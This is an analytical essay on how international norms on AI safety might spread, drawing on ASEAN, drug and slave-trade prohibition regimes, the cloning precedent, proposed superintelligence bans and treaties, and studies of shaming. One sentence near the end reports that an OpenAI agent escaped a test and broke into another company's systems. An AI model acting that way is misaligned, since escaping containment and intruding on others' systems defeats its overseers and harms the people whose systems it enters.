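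Singapore is too small to impose norms on other countries and has instead acted as a host. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from leading American and Chinese institutions, who agreed on priorities for safety research on assessing AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and controlling them after release. The resulting Singapore Consensus avoids policy, which is probably why people from rival countries could sign it.

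ASEAN's think tanks had similarly made cooperative security acceptable by removing the parts governments would have refused. The region's AI rules follow the same pattern. ASEAN's 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary, and Singapore relies mostly on voluntary frameworks at home, although its prime minister signed the September call, which asks companies to accept mandatory testing. If Singapore made testing compulsory for models sold there, it would show that localization can lead to firmer rules.

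### Brazil, Kenya and South Africa

Governments in Africa and Latin America often give more priority to who benefits from AI than to who controls it. Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and abusive text to make OpenAI's chatbot safer, so some Kenyans first encountered AI safety as badly paid work for a foreign company. Kenya's government nevertheless joined the international network of AI safety institutes when it launched in 2024, and was the only African member. South Africa used its G20 presidency in 2025 to promote computing power and skills for Africa. Both governments signed the September call.

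Brazil hosted the July 2025 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, where leaders asked for UN-led governance of AI and defended each country's right to develop it. Brazil became a founding member of WAICO a year later and was not among the first signatories of the September call. But it also wants prohibitions. Its Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would ban some uses, and its diplomats were among those seeking the fastest negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

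A government that wants equal access can therefore still support red lines, but this aim affects which ones it will accept. Brazil gives up little by banning weapons it does not plan to build, whereas a limit on training large models could keep it from developing an industry it hopes to have.

### The clause on gaps between countries

In the September call, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories address these concerns by promising to tighten oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in who benefits from AI.

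It is reasonable to infer that the organisers included this wording to attract governments such as Kenya's, because governments had ranked capacity first in the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, but there is no public record of the drafting to confirm it. The Bletchley declaration had used similar language about the digital divide, but the wording in the September call sets a condition on how states may pursue safety.

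That condition could make a strict rule harder to apply. Keeping a dangerous model away from foreign users widens the gap almost by definition. In the summer of 2026 the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and participants at the Brookings dialogue said that many members of Pax Silica wanted assurances that they would still get American models. A signatory could cite the clause against any safety rule that widens the gap. This would be a dispute over how to apply the norm, which according to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann need not weaken the norm itself.

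Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could also use the clause. A ban would stop the United States and China from moving further ahead, and a government such as Kenya's might find that more persuasive than a forecast of human extinction. Much would depend on the ban's design, because a cap on the size of training runs would leave today's leaders with the models they already have, and countries without any would have good reason to call that unfair.

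### Does adaptation spread the norm or empty it?

The ASEAN Regional Forum is the best evidence for adaptation. Few Asian states would have joined a European-style organisation with inspectors, but China and the United States both joined the reduced version. Acharya reports that Chinese officials came to prefer cooperative security to balance-of-power politics. He also expects localized norms to last longer than norms that outsiders impose, because people choose them. Brazil's campaign on medicines shows that local changes can also improve the international rule for everyone.

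In 1995 the forum's members planned to move from building confidence to preventing conflicts and then to dealing with them. Thirty years later they have barely moved beyond building confidence, and the forum did not stop China from building military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. Localization may lead to a stronger norm, as Acharya hoped, but governments can also keep the weaker local version indefinitely.

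Shared language about AI safety may hide a lack of progress. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares official texts from the European Union, the United States and China and finds that all three refer to safety and risk but treat AI as different things. European officials regulate AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to optimise, and Chinese officials as infrastructure that must serve social stability and the state. A promise of "safe" AI would not constrain governments that each define the word for themselves, since the EU could keep it by certifying a product and China by censoring a chatbot.

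Acharya requires that pruning leave the core of a norm intact, and what counts as the core depends on the demand. For human control of frontier AI, much of the value lies in each government checking its own companies, which China could do well without foreign inspectors. But for specific red lines and a ban on superintelligence, each great power would have to trust that the other was not secretly continuing the banned work. They would have no basis for that trust without outside verification, so a localized version of either demand without such verification would lose its core.

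China mostly disputes how AI safety norms are applied, meaning who sets the rules, who checks compliance, and who gets the technology. President Trump has come closer to attacking the norms' validity by rejecting international control of AI altogether, although he still says that AI should be safe. According to research on norm disputes, a powerful challenger to a norm's validity endangers it more than dozens of governments that want to amend it. China's objections could still do lasting damage if the argument over development and security never ends.

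Governments can combine access with verification. Under the 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and were promised help with civilian nuclear power. A similar exchange could offer developing countries the computing power and training they now ask for if they accept verification. WAICO's published functions cover access but not verification.

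## Global prohibition regimes and a ban on superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would require more than verification between governments. Because companies develop AI, every country would also have to make building superintelligence a crime and prosecute its own engineers and executives who broke the law. States already treat piracy, slave trading and aircraft hijacking this way. *Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann, 1990) examines how such worldwide prohibitions come about and why some work far better than others.

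A global prohibition regime is a set of international rules and national criminal laws that forbids an activity everywhere, for states and private persons alike. Nadelmann saw two main reasons why governments create them. Police in one country cannot stop cross-border crime without help from other countries, and many people feel strongly that certain activities are wrong wherever they happen. He counted conscience and humanitarian sentiment among these feelings, along with fear, prejudice and the urge to convert others.

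### Five stages, and the slave trade

Most of these regimes developed in much the same way, according to the passages of Nadelmann's article excerpted in a student's reading notes, *Nadelman* (2008):

1. Most societies accept the activity under some conditions, and states often take part in it.
2. Legal scholars, religious groups and other "moral entrepreneurs" redefine it as an evil, and open government involvement gradually loses its legitimacy.
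3. Campaigners press all states to make it a crime and to sign conventions against it.
4. Much of the world has criminal laws against it and police who enforce them, and international institutions coordinate their work.
5. The activity survives only on a small scale and in obscure places.

Some regimes never reach the fifth stage. Nadelmann's moral entrepreneurs closely resemble Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs, but he gives powerful states a larger role. The norms that succeed typically "mirror the criminal laws of states that have dominated global society".

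The Atlantic slave trade went through all five stages. In the eighteenth century European governments chartered slave-trading companies, and by the later decades of the century British ships carried more captives than any other country's. Parliament outlawed the British trade in 1807, after two decades of campaigning by Quakers, evangelicals and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano. Britain then paid Spain and Portugal to restrict their own trades, signed treaties that let its navy search foreign ships, and in 1850 sent warships into Brazilian ports to seize slave ships. Brazil, by then the largest buyer, began to enforce its own ban that year. Even so, traders took about three million people across the Atlantic after 1807, and the trade ended only in the 1860s.

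The navy also struggled to prove that a ship was trading in slaves, because the crew could land the captives, or throw them overboard, before a patrol came alongside. Later treaties therefore allowed the navy to seize a ship with no captives aboard if it carried shackles, spare planks for a slave deck, or far more water than its crew could drink. Drafters of a superintelligence ban face a similar problem and also have to forbid preparations.

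### What makes an activity hard to suppress

In Nadelmann's view, some activities are hard to suppress even with commitment and money. Suppression is hardest when an activity requires only cheap, common resources and no special skill, when it is easy to hide and unlikely to be reported, and when demand is strong and people will not accept a substitute. New technology can change any of these conditions.

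Drugs meet all five conditions. Poor farmers can grow poppies and coca, a crude laboratory can refine them, and a suitcase can hold enough of the product to be worth a fortune. Neither the buyer nor the seller wants to call the police. *Change is Possible* (Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter) shows that until 1961 the international system regulated the trade rather than prohibiting it, and that the system has concentrated almost entirely on supply. *The global drug prohibition regime* (Sánchez-Avilés and Ditrych, 2017) attributes the shift to prohibition to a group of powerful states, which supports Nadelmann's view of how such regimes start. Nearly every state has joined the 1961 convention, yet roughly 300 million people use illegal drugs each year. The regime has not moved past the fourth stage in more than sixty years.

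Analysts disagree about whether that amounts to failure. LSE IDEAS's *Ending the Drug Wars* (2014) blames the enforcement-led strategy for mass incarceration in the United States, violence in Latin America and an HIV epidemic in Russia. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime had replied to earlier criticism of this kind in *Confronting unintended consequences* (2009), arguing that drugs are scarce and expensive because they are illegal. In 2005 a gram of cocaine cost nine dollars in Bolivia, about a tenth of the American price. The office thought that without prohibition, sellers would develop markets in poorer countries too.

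Both could be right about drugs, but the defence would not work for superintelligence. A law that halves cocaine use does some good, but if the campaigners are right that one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a law that halves the number of attempts to build one may only delay that outcome. Their regime would have to reach the fifth stage before the first violation succeeded. The regime against the slave trade took six decades after the British ban to reach that stage.

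The scores below are rough judgements, like the earlier ones on which norms spread.

| What makes suppression hard | Atlantic slave trade | Illegal drugs | Building superintelligence, late 2026 | If AI does more of the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, common resources | No: it took ocean-going ships | Yes | No: it takes scarce chips and huge sites | Less computing may be enough |
| Little skill needed | No | Yes | No: few people can do it | AI could replace many of the experts |
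| Easy to conceal | Partly: a slaver was hard to find but easy to recognise | Yes | No for large training runs, yes for copied models and new methods | Smaller sites would be easier to hide |
| Harm goes unreported | Partly: captives could not complain, but informers could | Yes | Partly: employees may talk, but there is no victim beforehand | Fewer employees would know |
| Strong demand, no substitute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Demand would probably grow |

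At present, a ban on superintelligence looks easier to enforce than a ban on drugs, and closer in this respect to the ban on the slave trade. The largest training sites use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space, and only a few factories can make the chips. Demand, however, would make enforcement harder, because investors and governments want the most capable AI available and do not yet believe that specialised systems would be an adequate substitute.

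The favourable scores may not last, because the computing needed for a given level of performance is falling. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Suppose a law sets its limit at 10^26 operations, the figure in a 2025 Senate bill on AI testing that Congress Docket summarises. After four years, or six halvings, a developer could get the same performance with a 64th of the computing, about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. If AI research doubled the pace, there would be twelve halvings in that time, and a 4,096th would be enough. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary university clusters.

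That acceleration may already have begun. According to Reason, the evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR measured performance, not computing needs, so the halving time may not have changed by the same factor. But the favourable scores on skill, concealment and reporting all depend on research staying slow and labour-intensive. Chips will probably remain a bottleneck the longest, because building a chip factory takes years even with good advice.

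Copying also makes a ban harder to enforce, because a developer can store a trained model on a few disks and send it abroad in an afternoon. Police can take a ship out of the trade by seizing it, but they cannot be sure of doing the same with a model because other copies may exist.

### The two bills

Alex Sobel's British bill and the American one from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar both date from September 2026. Stan reported that Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets backbenchers propose legislation in a brief speech. The table draws on Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on Reason's reading of the American bill, and on the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by Sobel's campaign partner, ControlAI.

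| | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
| Earlier steps forbidden | Developing, owning, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits | Automating AI research; recklessly improving skills such as independent hacking |
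| Penalties for people | Up to 20 years in prison | Up to life in prison |
| Penalties for companies | "Corporate death penalty" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Duty abroad | Pursue international agreements and export controls | Seek a worldwide prohibition |

The American definition sets a lower threshold than most campaigners' definitions. It would cover a system that equals people across a broad range of tasks, or one that somebody could easily modify to do so. The British draft instead defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. It would exclude a machine that surpassed every scientist if that machine could not overcome the police, and it might include a narrow system that could disable the army.

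In both countries, the rules on earlier steps would take effect first. The American bill lists the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research as a precursor trait. Its sponsors have said that current models can automate research and hack into computers, so Reason appears right that the bill's wording would outlaw today's AI, though some supporters may welcome that. Under the British draft, courts would presume a substantial risk whenever a developer's work had materially improved a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology on its own. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had failed to weigh that risk properly, or had gone ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

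Neither bill is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce their bill. The British bill's second reading was due on 13 November, according to Stan. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government opposes the bill and is "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

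Another American proposal targets data centres, the most visible input to AI development. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill that would prohibit the construction of new AI data centres and whose findings quote the Statement on Superintelligence. Inspectors could check compliance from the air. However, existing sites could keep running, and they would become more useful every year as costs fell.

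### Self-improvement and draft treaties

In early November, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, which campaigners had asked governments in September to limit or halt. He later said that a "skinny bill" dealing only with RSI should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Such a narrow rule is a specific red line that would leave companies free to build more capable models by older methods, though much more slowly if METR is right about the source of the recent acceleration.

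The American bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without a definition, according to Reason, so its sponsors still have to define it. ControlAI's draft is more exact and would forbid AI research in which an AI system shapes the aims or methods, unless a person has approved them before each important stage. A company could try to comply by having an engineer approve a hundred machine-designed experiments in one morning.

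The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In November 2025 its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 of the leading chips of the time would have to keep the hardware in monitored sites. The parties would also outlaw research that makes superintelligence easier to build or the treaty harder to verify.

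The limit is strict, at about a twentieth of the computing that outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. MIRI's researchers chose a low figure partly because methods keep improving. They admitted that the political will for such a treaty did not exist.

ControlAI's draft sets out what a treaty should contain but is not itself a treaty text. The proposed contents include prohibition, inspection and measures to "induce the accession of non-parties", presumably trade benefits or sanctions. The draft would also require British ministers to convene an international meeting in each half of the year. Governments have not adopted either text as a basis for negotiation.

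These efforts belong to Nadelmann's third stage, since campaigners are asking states for criminal laws and a convention. Most governments are still at the first stage. They regard building the most capable AI as legitimate, and the most powerful of them encourage it. The second stage has only partly happened, because politicians who condemn superintelligence are still a minority. One of them, a member of the House of Lords, asked ministers in January 2026 to prevent its development in Britain and champion a worldwide prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

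Such a mixture is not unusual, since Britain outlawed its slave trade while most of its neighbours continued theirs. The difference is that Britain was the dominant naval power. In Nadelmann's theory, whether the strongest state has written a norm into criminal law matters more than whether a third of states support it, so an American statute would advance the regime more than dozens of signatures.

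### The argument for a ban and the objections to it

The case for such a regime depends on four premises:

1. Lawmakers can define the activity they want to forbid.
2. Inspectors can detect breaches before it is too late.
3. The leading powers would gain more from a ban than from a race.
4. People will condemn the building of something that does not yet exist.

States might create a regime that does not work if lawmakers cannot define the banned activity or inspectors cannot detect it. They would probably never create a regime at all without great-power support or moral condemnation.

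Critics can point out that campaigners have not settled on a definition of superintelligence. ControlAI's website defines it as AI more powerful than any nation, while its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines it as systems that could slip out of human oversight, threaten a country's security on their own and destabilise relations between states. The usual reply is that lawmakers can forbid measurable preparations and leave the end product vague, as the treaties on slavers' equipment did. This works if innocent people rarely make the same preparations. Honest merchants had little use for hundreds of shackles, but a company training a large model may just want to sell a better coding assistant. Any clear rule would therefore also forbid a good deal of useful work.

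ControlAI's draft is strongest on detection. Designated chip and computing suppliers would keep registers of their customers, and inspectors could test a model without letting the developer watch or record the test. People who reported violations in good faith would get immunity. Together with satellite images and chip records, these measures would probably expose a commercial laboratory that tried to train a very large model in secret.

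A government might also cheat on a ban in secret. After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments had little inside information about it until a senior scientist defected in 1989. That convention had no inspectors, so a treaty with strong inspection rights should make cheating easier to detect. But a secret AI programme might need far fewer people, especially if AI did much of the work. Each side would also have to admit foreign inspectors to its military data centres.

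**The interests of the leading powers.** A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it, at a cost *C* to every country. If control holds, the winner gains *G* and the loser loses the same amount. For a government with a probability *w* of winning, racing is worth

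(1 − *p*)(2*w* − 1)*G* − *pC*,

while a ban that nobody breaks is worth zero. Two evenly matched rivals each have *w* = 0.5, so the first term disappears and any risk at all makes the ban better. A country that expects to lose should want a ban even if it sees no danger. The leader is harder to persuade. With *w* = 0.8 and a catastrophe ten times as bad as losing the race, it should prefer a ban only if it puts *p* above about 6 per cent.

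The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody cheats. It also leaves out the benefits of advanced AI that rivals could share, and including them would make racing more attractive. Still, the calculation helps explain why the American and Chinese governments could hear the same warnings as the campaigners and reach different conclusions. Many signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence would put the danger well above 6 per cent, whereas President Trump talks as though it were close to zero and the United States were sure to win.

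Great powers sometimes accept large costs. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. But although Britain gave up a profitable trade, it did not fear that a rival would use that trade to conquer it. Once it had banned its own trade, it also had a commercial reason to stop its competitors'. If the United States restrained its own companies, it would have an even stronger reason to press China to do the same.

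Anger is easier to direct at people than at a technology. In a September release from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders attacked "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and Casar complained that AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". These lines give voters someone to blame, but they support regulating AI companies at least as well as they support a permanent prohibition. Campaigners against slavery and piracy could also name victims. Human cloning is the best evidence that people can condemn a practice before it has any.

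### The precedent of human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Governments almost immediately began to forbid human cloning. UNESCO's members declared reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity that November, and in January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a binding protocol prohibiting it. Dozens of countries have since outlawed it. A company called Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced any evidence, and nobody has credibly claimed one since.

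So people can condemn an activity before anyone has done it. But campaigners against human cloning had advantages that campaigners against superintelligence lack. Dolly the sheep had shown that the technique worked in mammals, and anyone could imagine a cloned child. Lawmakers could also define the forbidden act in a sentence, as implanting a cloned embryo in a womb.

By most of Nadelmann's criteria, human cloning should have been hard to suppress. It takes a modest laboratory and skills that many embryologists have, a clinic could hide it, and the parents would have no reason to report it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had produced babies with edited genes, breaking a closely related taboo, and his government learned of it too late to prevent the births. The ban on cloning holds because very few people want a clone. Infertile couples have other ways to have children,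 and no army or investor expects to profit from cloning. Demand may therefore matter more than the other four criteria combined. If so, a ban on superintelligence would be especially hard to maintain, because demand is the criterion on which it scores worst.

The attempt at a worldwide treaty on cloning is even less encouraging. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty banning only reproductive cloning, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for medical research. They argued partly that once laboratories had made such embryos, nobody could reliably stop a doctor from implanting one. Britain and other countries that wanted the research refused. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

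AI campaigners could repeat this quarrel. A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to enforce, but each precursor they add to the ban brings in new opponents who want that precursor for something else. Casar's skinny bill is an attempt to pass a narrower rule, and supporters of the full ban will have to decide whether to accept it. Failure mattered little in the cloning negotiations because almost nobody was trying to make a clone.

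## How well these models predict

Nobody has counted how often a partial prohibition leads to a complete one, though that figure would help supporters of a full ban judge Casar's narrower bill. Political scientists built most of their models of advocacy from campaigns that had already succeeded, and they wanted to explain those campaigns rather than forecast new ones.

### Studying the winners

Bloomfield thought the early focus on successful norms had made resistance look futile. That focus is a serious problem for forecasting, because a feature that all successful campaigns share predicts success only if failed campaigns lack it.

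Bloomfield discusses the effort to create global labour standards for workers in poor countries. The usual hypotheses predict that it would do well, because it had vulnerable victims and a universal claim and could build on existing human rights. But its opponents, mainly from developing countries, called it a new form of protectionism that the North wanted to impose on the South, and it largely failed. China's talk of an equal right to develop AI could work against red lines in much the same way.

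Other failures fit the hypotheses better. Surin Pitsuwan's proposal to ASEAN clashed with its members' most important norm, and the campaign against depleted uranium lacked powerful gatekeepers. But a handful of cases cannot show how often campaigns fail, and the least successful ones probably left few records to study.

Price accepted part of this criticism but replied that researchers had also chosen cases where activists seemed likely to fail. Matthew Evangelista, for example, studied Soviet scientists who worked with Western colleagues for limits on nuclear tests and missile defences, and concluded that activists seldom get access to a centralised state but can have great influence once they do. Activists have more ways to reach officials in a decentralised state, but new policies are harder to carry out there. On this view, AI campaigners should expect little movement in Beijing until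 they have persuaded the right officials, and many hearings and bills in Washington but little new policy. Access may still not be enough, since the scientists who took their red lines to senior Chinese officials in 2024 have not got them adopted.

### Tipping points found afterwards

Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that no theory predicts where a norm will tip. Analysts therefore identify the tipping point after the cascade has happened, and then cite it to explain the cascade.

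The one-third estimate is also hard to refute. If landmines tipped at 15%, as Petrova thinks, they could be one of the rare exceptions the estimate allows. The stalled weapons talks do not contradict the estimate either, because it is only a minimum. A campaigner can learn very little from an estimate compatible with both outcomes.

Analysts can avoid the circularity by asking why countries are adopting a norm, as the suffrage researchers did, because they can ask this while a campaign is still going on. If governments start to adopt a rule that nobody at home has demanded, a cascade has probably begun, however many countries have adopted it so far.

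Granovetter's threshold model offers a different defence, which is that even a correct theory could not forecast a cascade precisely if one government's slightly higher threshold can stop all the others from joining. This may excuse the theorists, but people planning a campaign would still have no precise forecast to work from.

### Norms that weaken

The life cycle model only describes norms moving from emergence to internalization, but states also abandon norms. *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (Panke and Petersohn 2012) includes the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare among its cases. Under a 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol, a submarine had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. Germany abandoned this rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the raid on Pearl Harbor. The rule was clear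 and the main naval powers had accepted it, but it did not survive a war in which breaking it was very useful.

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, studied six cases to learn when challengers abolish a norm and when they only limit it. They found that governments challenge a norm by breaking it when no international negotiating system covers that norm. This is a reason to keep AI talks going even if they produce no prohibition, because governments that object to a norm could dispute it there instead of breaking it.

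In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) think these reports of norm death are mistaken. They re-examined the norms on submarine warfare, mercenaries, torture and declarations of war, and concluded that states had modified or replaced them, or no longer needed them. They argue that a norm can survive many violations because it belongs to a larger structure of rules. The norm against wartime plunder supports their argument. Napoleon's enemies chose not to plunder France in 1815, and later treaties extended the principle. The Nazis looted much of Europe, but in 1945 the Western Allies resisted Soviet demands to plunder Germany, and the norm was stronger afterwards.

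Both sides have a point, but they consider only whether the norm survives, not whether the people it protects do. Requirements to test AI models could lapse for some years and recover, as the norm against plunder did. But if campaigners are right about superintelligence, a ban on it might not survive its first serious violation, because there might be nobody left to restore it.

### Statistical tests of shaming

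The boomerang pattern and the spiral model both assume that governments respond to criticism from abroad, and researchers have tested this statistically. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She recorded whether Amnesty International, two Western news magazines and the UN Commission on Human Rights had criticised each country in a given year, and looked at its conduct the following year, allowing for its past record, wealth, population, form of government, wars and treaty commitments.

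She scored political terror, meaning abuses such as killings and torture, from 0 to 8, and violations of political rights such as fair elections from 0 to 6. Countries criticised by all three sources scored about 0.17 points higher on terror the next year than countries criticised by none, and about 0.06 points lower on violations of political rights. Neither difference was statistically significant. When she analysed torture and disappearances separately, she found significant increases in both, and the improvement in political rights became marginally significant once she allowed for how critics choose their targets.

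Hafner-Burton found that government terror never clearly declined after criticism, even ten years later. She also concluded that governments often improve political rights after criticism while continuing or even increasing terror, but her main results don't quite justify that. She suggests that leaders can pass an election law more easily than they can control the police, and that some hold the elections their critics want and then use violence to win them. A government under pressure over AI could similarly open a testing office while its army or its companies continued the work that had alarmed people.

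Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, used Reuters reports to track how more than 400 human rights organisations dealt with governments. They report in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* that criticism from these organisations achieved nothing by itself. It worked when the country also had many rights groups of its own, or when foreign governments, international bodies or individuals abroad joined in. Pressure from abroad mattered more than the presence of domestic groups, and could work even where there were none.

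A third approach considers governments that avoided abuses because they feared criticism. *Get the word out* (2024) argues that earlier studies overlooked them. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* gives the example of Mexico in 1994, where the army had surrounded the Zapatista rebels but the government negotiated because journalists and activists around the world were watching. The essay measures the threat of shaming by the amount of human rights monitoring in a country. Torture was about 60% less common where monitoring was very high than where it was very low, but actual shaming had no effect.

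| Study | Period | Pressure measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafner-Burton | 1975–2000 | Criticism by Amnesty, news magazines and the UN | No clear fall in terror; some improvement in political rights |
| Murdie and Davis | 1992–2004 | Criticism by NGOs, alone or with other pressure | Improvement only when others join in |
| OpenGlobalRights | 1976–2017 | Monitoring, as a sign that criticism is likely | Less abuse where monitoring is high |

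The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. They also relied on imperfect records of abuse. In her chapter in Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito's volume, Sikkink notes that the standard scores make Brazil look worse under democracy than in the last years of military rule, which almost no specialist on Brazil believes. In the 1970s, American diplomats reporting on abuses there got most of their information from Brazilian officials, while hundreds of groups now document police violence. The terror scale that Hafner-Burton used also does not distinguish between numbers of unlawful killings above fifty, so it would miss a fall from 200 to 80. Sikkink has an interest in defending models she helped to create, but these faults are real and could hide some of the good that shaming does.

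Reviewers have not found that naming and shaming has a consistent effect. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* covers 23 reports on mass atrocities and related abuses, and their results were mixed. Snyder (2019) thought social science offered "at best tenuous support" for relying on shame.

All these studies concern how governments treat people, and none tests whether shame can make a state give up a valuable technology. The finding most relevant to AI is probably that NGOs need other governments to join in, but the governments best placed to do so may be the least willing. *Q&A* (2023), an interview released by the University of Chicago, explains that leaders have most influence when they shame an ally, but are reluctant to do it because it puts their own security and trade at risk. Britain and Canada are in that position with the United States.

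### Advocacy after the 1990s

Conditions for activists have changed since scholars developed these models. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 130 countries have repressed NGOs over the past three decades, mostly through restrictive laws rather than violence. India barred 14,500 NGOs from receiving foreign money between 2014 and 2019. Where governments treat groups with foreign partners as foreign agents, activists have good reason to avoid the boomerang strategy, because working with foreign allies makes them easier to prosecute. Leaving the country protects them only partly. One database records 390 cases between 1991 and 2019 in which governments acted against activists in exile.

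Price had wondered as early as 2003 whether the 1990s were exceptional. When states agreed on the landmine treaty, the Kyoto Protocol and the International Criminal Court, left-of-centre governments held power in much of the West. If those governments' support was decisive, the models fit that decade better than they fit advocacy in general.

Great-power rivalry further reduces a campaign's chances, since either side can dismiss a proposed limit as favouring the other, but it does not rule out success. The scientists Evangelista studied worked during the Cold War. He found that hard-liners in Washington and Moscow had strengthened one another, because each side's hostility seemed to justify the other's. Private contacts between scientists eventually helped to weaken this cycle, though the scientists needed decades.

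Activists have also adapted. Hall and colleagues describe NGOs that cooperate with officials, lawyers who work for free, and celebrities who get meetings that many NGOs cannot. AI campaigners already use all three. But most of them work in countries where they can operate freely, so they have hardly tested these methods under repression.

### Whether a rule can arrive before the technology

Even a campaign that is going well may take too long. Women's suffrage took 26 or 82 years to reach its tipping point, depending on the starting date. Weapons campaigns have been much quicker. The table gives the time to a treaty, because treaties are easier to date than tipping points. The emergence stage usually ended somewhat before the treaty.

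| Subject | Campaign or proposal begins | Treaty agreed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for wounded soldiers | 1859 | 1864 | 5 |
| Nuclear tests above ground | 1954 | 1963 | 9 |
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | 1995 | 9 |
| Landmines | 1992 | 1997 | 5 |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1997 | 1998, in Europe only | 1 |
| Cluster munitions | 2003 | 2008 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2012 | None by December 2026 | 14 so far |

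These times are misleadingly short, because all but one of the campaigns in the table got a treaty. If the table included every campaign that is still waiting or has given up, the typical wait would be much longer. Nuclear testing is probably the closest comparison with frontier AI, because the great powers had to restrain themselves. In 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru asked them to suspend all tests. Nine years later they agreed to stop all but underground tests, and a complete ban, opened for signature in 1996, has still not entered into force.

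AI changes a great deal in five years, the time the landmine campaign took. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than four years later one of the company's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, the computing needed for a given performance would fall to about a 180th in five years, so a treaty with a fixed computing limit could be out of date before states had ratified it.

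Faster communication helps with the early steps. Hall and colleagues note that digital tools have made campaigns quicker and cheaper to launch, and Norway's prime minister recruited other leaders for the September call by text message. But slow communication does not seem to have held back earlier treaties. Dunant's cause led to a treaty five years after the battle that prompted it, in an age of letters and steam trains, while the campaign against autonomous weapons has had social media throughout and has already taken almost three times as long. States still have to agree on definitions, and the powerful ones have to consent. Opponents can also use the same tools. CitizenGo, a conservative petition group, has 18 million members.

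The danger of arriving late also depends on what a campaign demands. States restricted landmines after armies had used them for decades, and they could do the same with autonomous weapons. A testing requirement that comes too late for one generation of models can still cover the next. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would remain useful after models became capable of giving it, but a ban on self-improvement might not, and a ban on superintelligence has to take effect before superintelligence is built.

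Drafters could save some time by agreeing on a weak treaty and strengthening it later. Price reported that this had often worked for environmental treaties, though nobody knew how often. States signed a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 that set no limits on any chemical. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set limits and lets its parties tighten those on listed chemicals without another round of ratification. Parties to an AI treaty could lower its computing limit in the same way. States would have to trust the body that made the change, and great powers would probably want a veto.

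### Forecasts the models can support

The models can still support conditional forecasts:

- If a group of countries can benefit from a rule by themselves, it may spread among them without the great powers. Testing models before they go on sale is such a rule, while a ban on superintelligence is not.
- If the United States and China both accept a limit, most other countries will probably follow quickly, as more than a hundred did within months of the 1963 test ban. Few of them have frontier companies to protect.
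- If only NGOs apply pressure, governments will probably change their language or make reforms that are easy to display. Pressure from other governments makes a change in conduct more likely.
- If great powers go to war while a forbidden system is useful to them, they may abandon the prohibition, however many states have endorsed it.

These forecasts don't include dates, but anyone following the campaigns can look for signs that a norm is gaining or losing strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) lists several dimensions researchers use, including a norm's legal character, its place in institutions, compliance with it, and how far states agree on it. The checklist below applies these dimensions to AI and adds signs from the suffrage research and from governments' excuses.

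| What to watch | Sign of a stronger norm | Sign of a weak or weakening norm |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for joining | Governments adopt the rule although nobody at home demands it | Governments join only under pressure or to get something in return |
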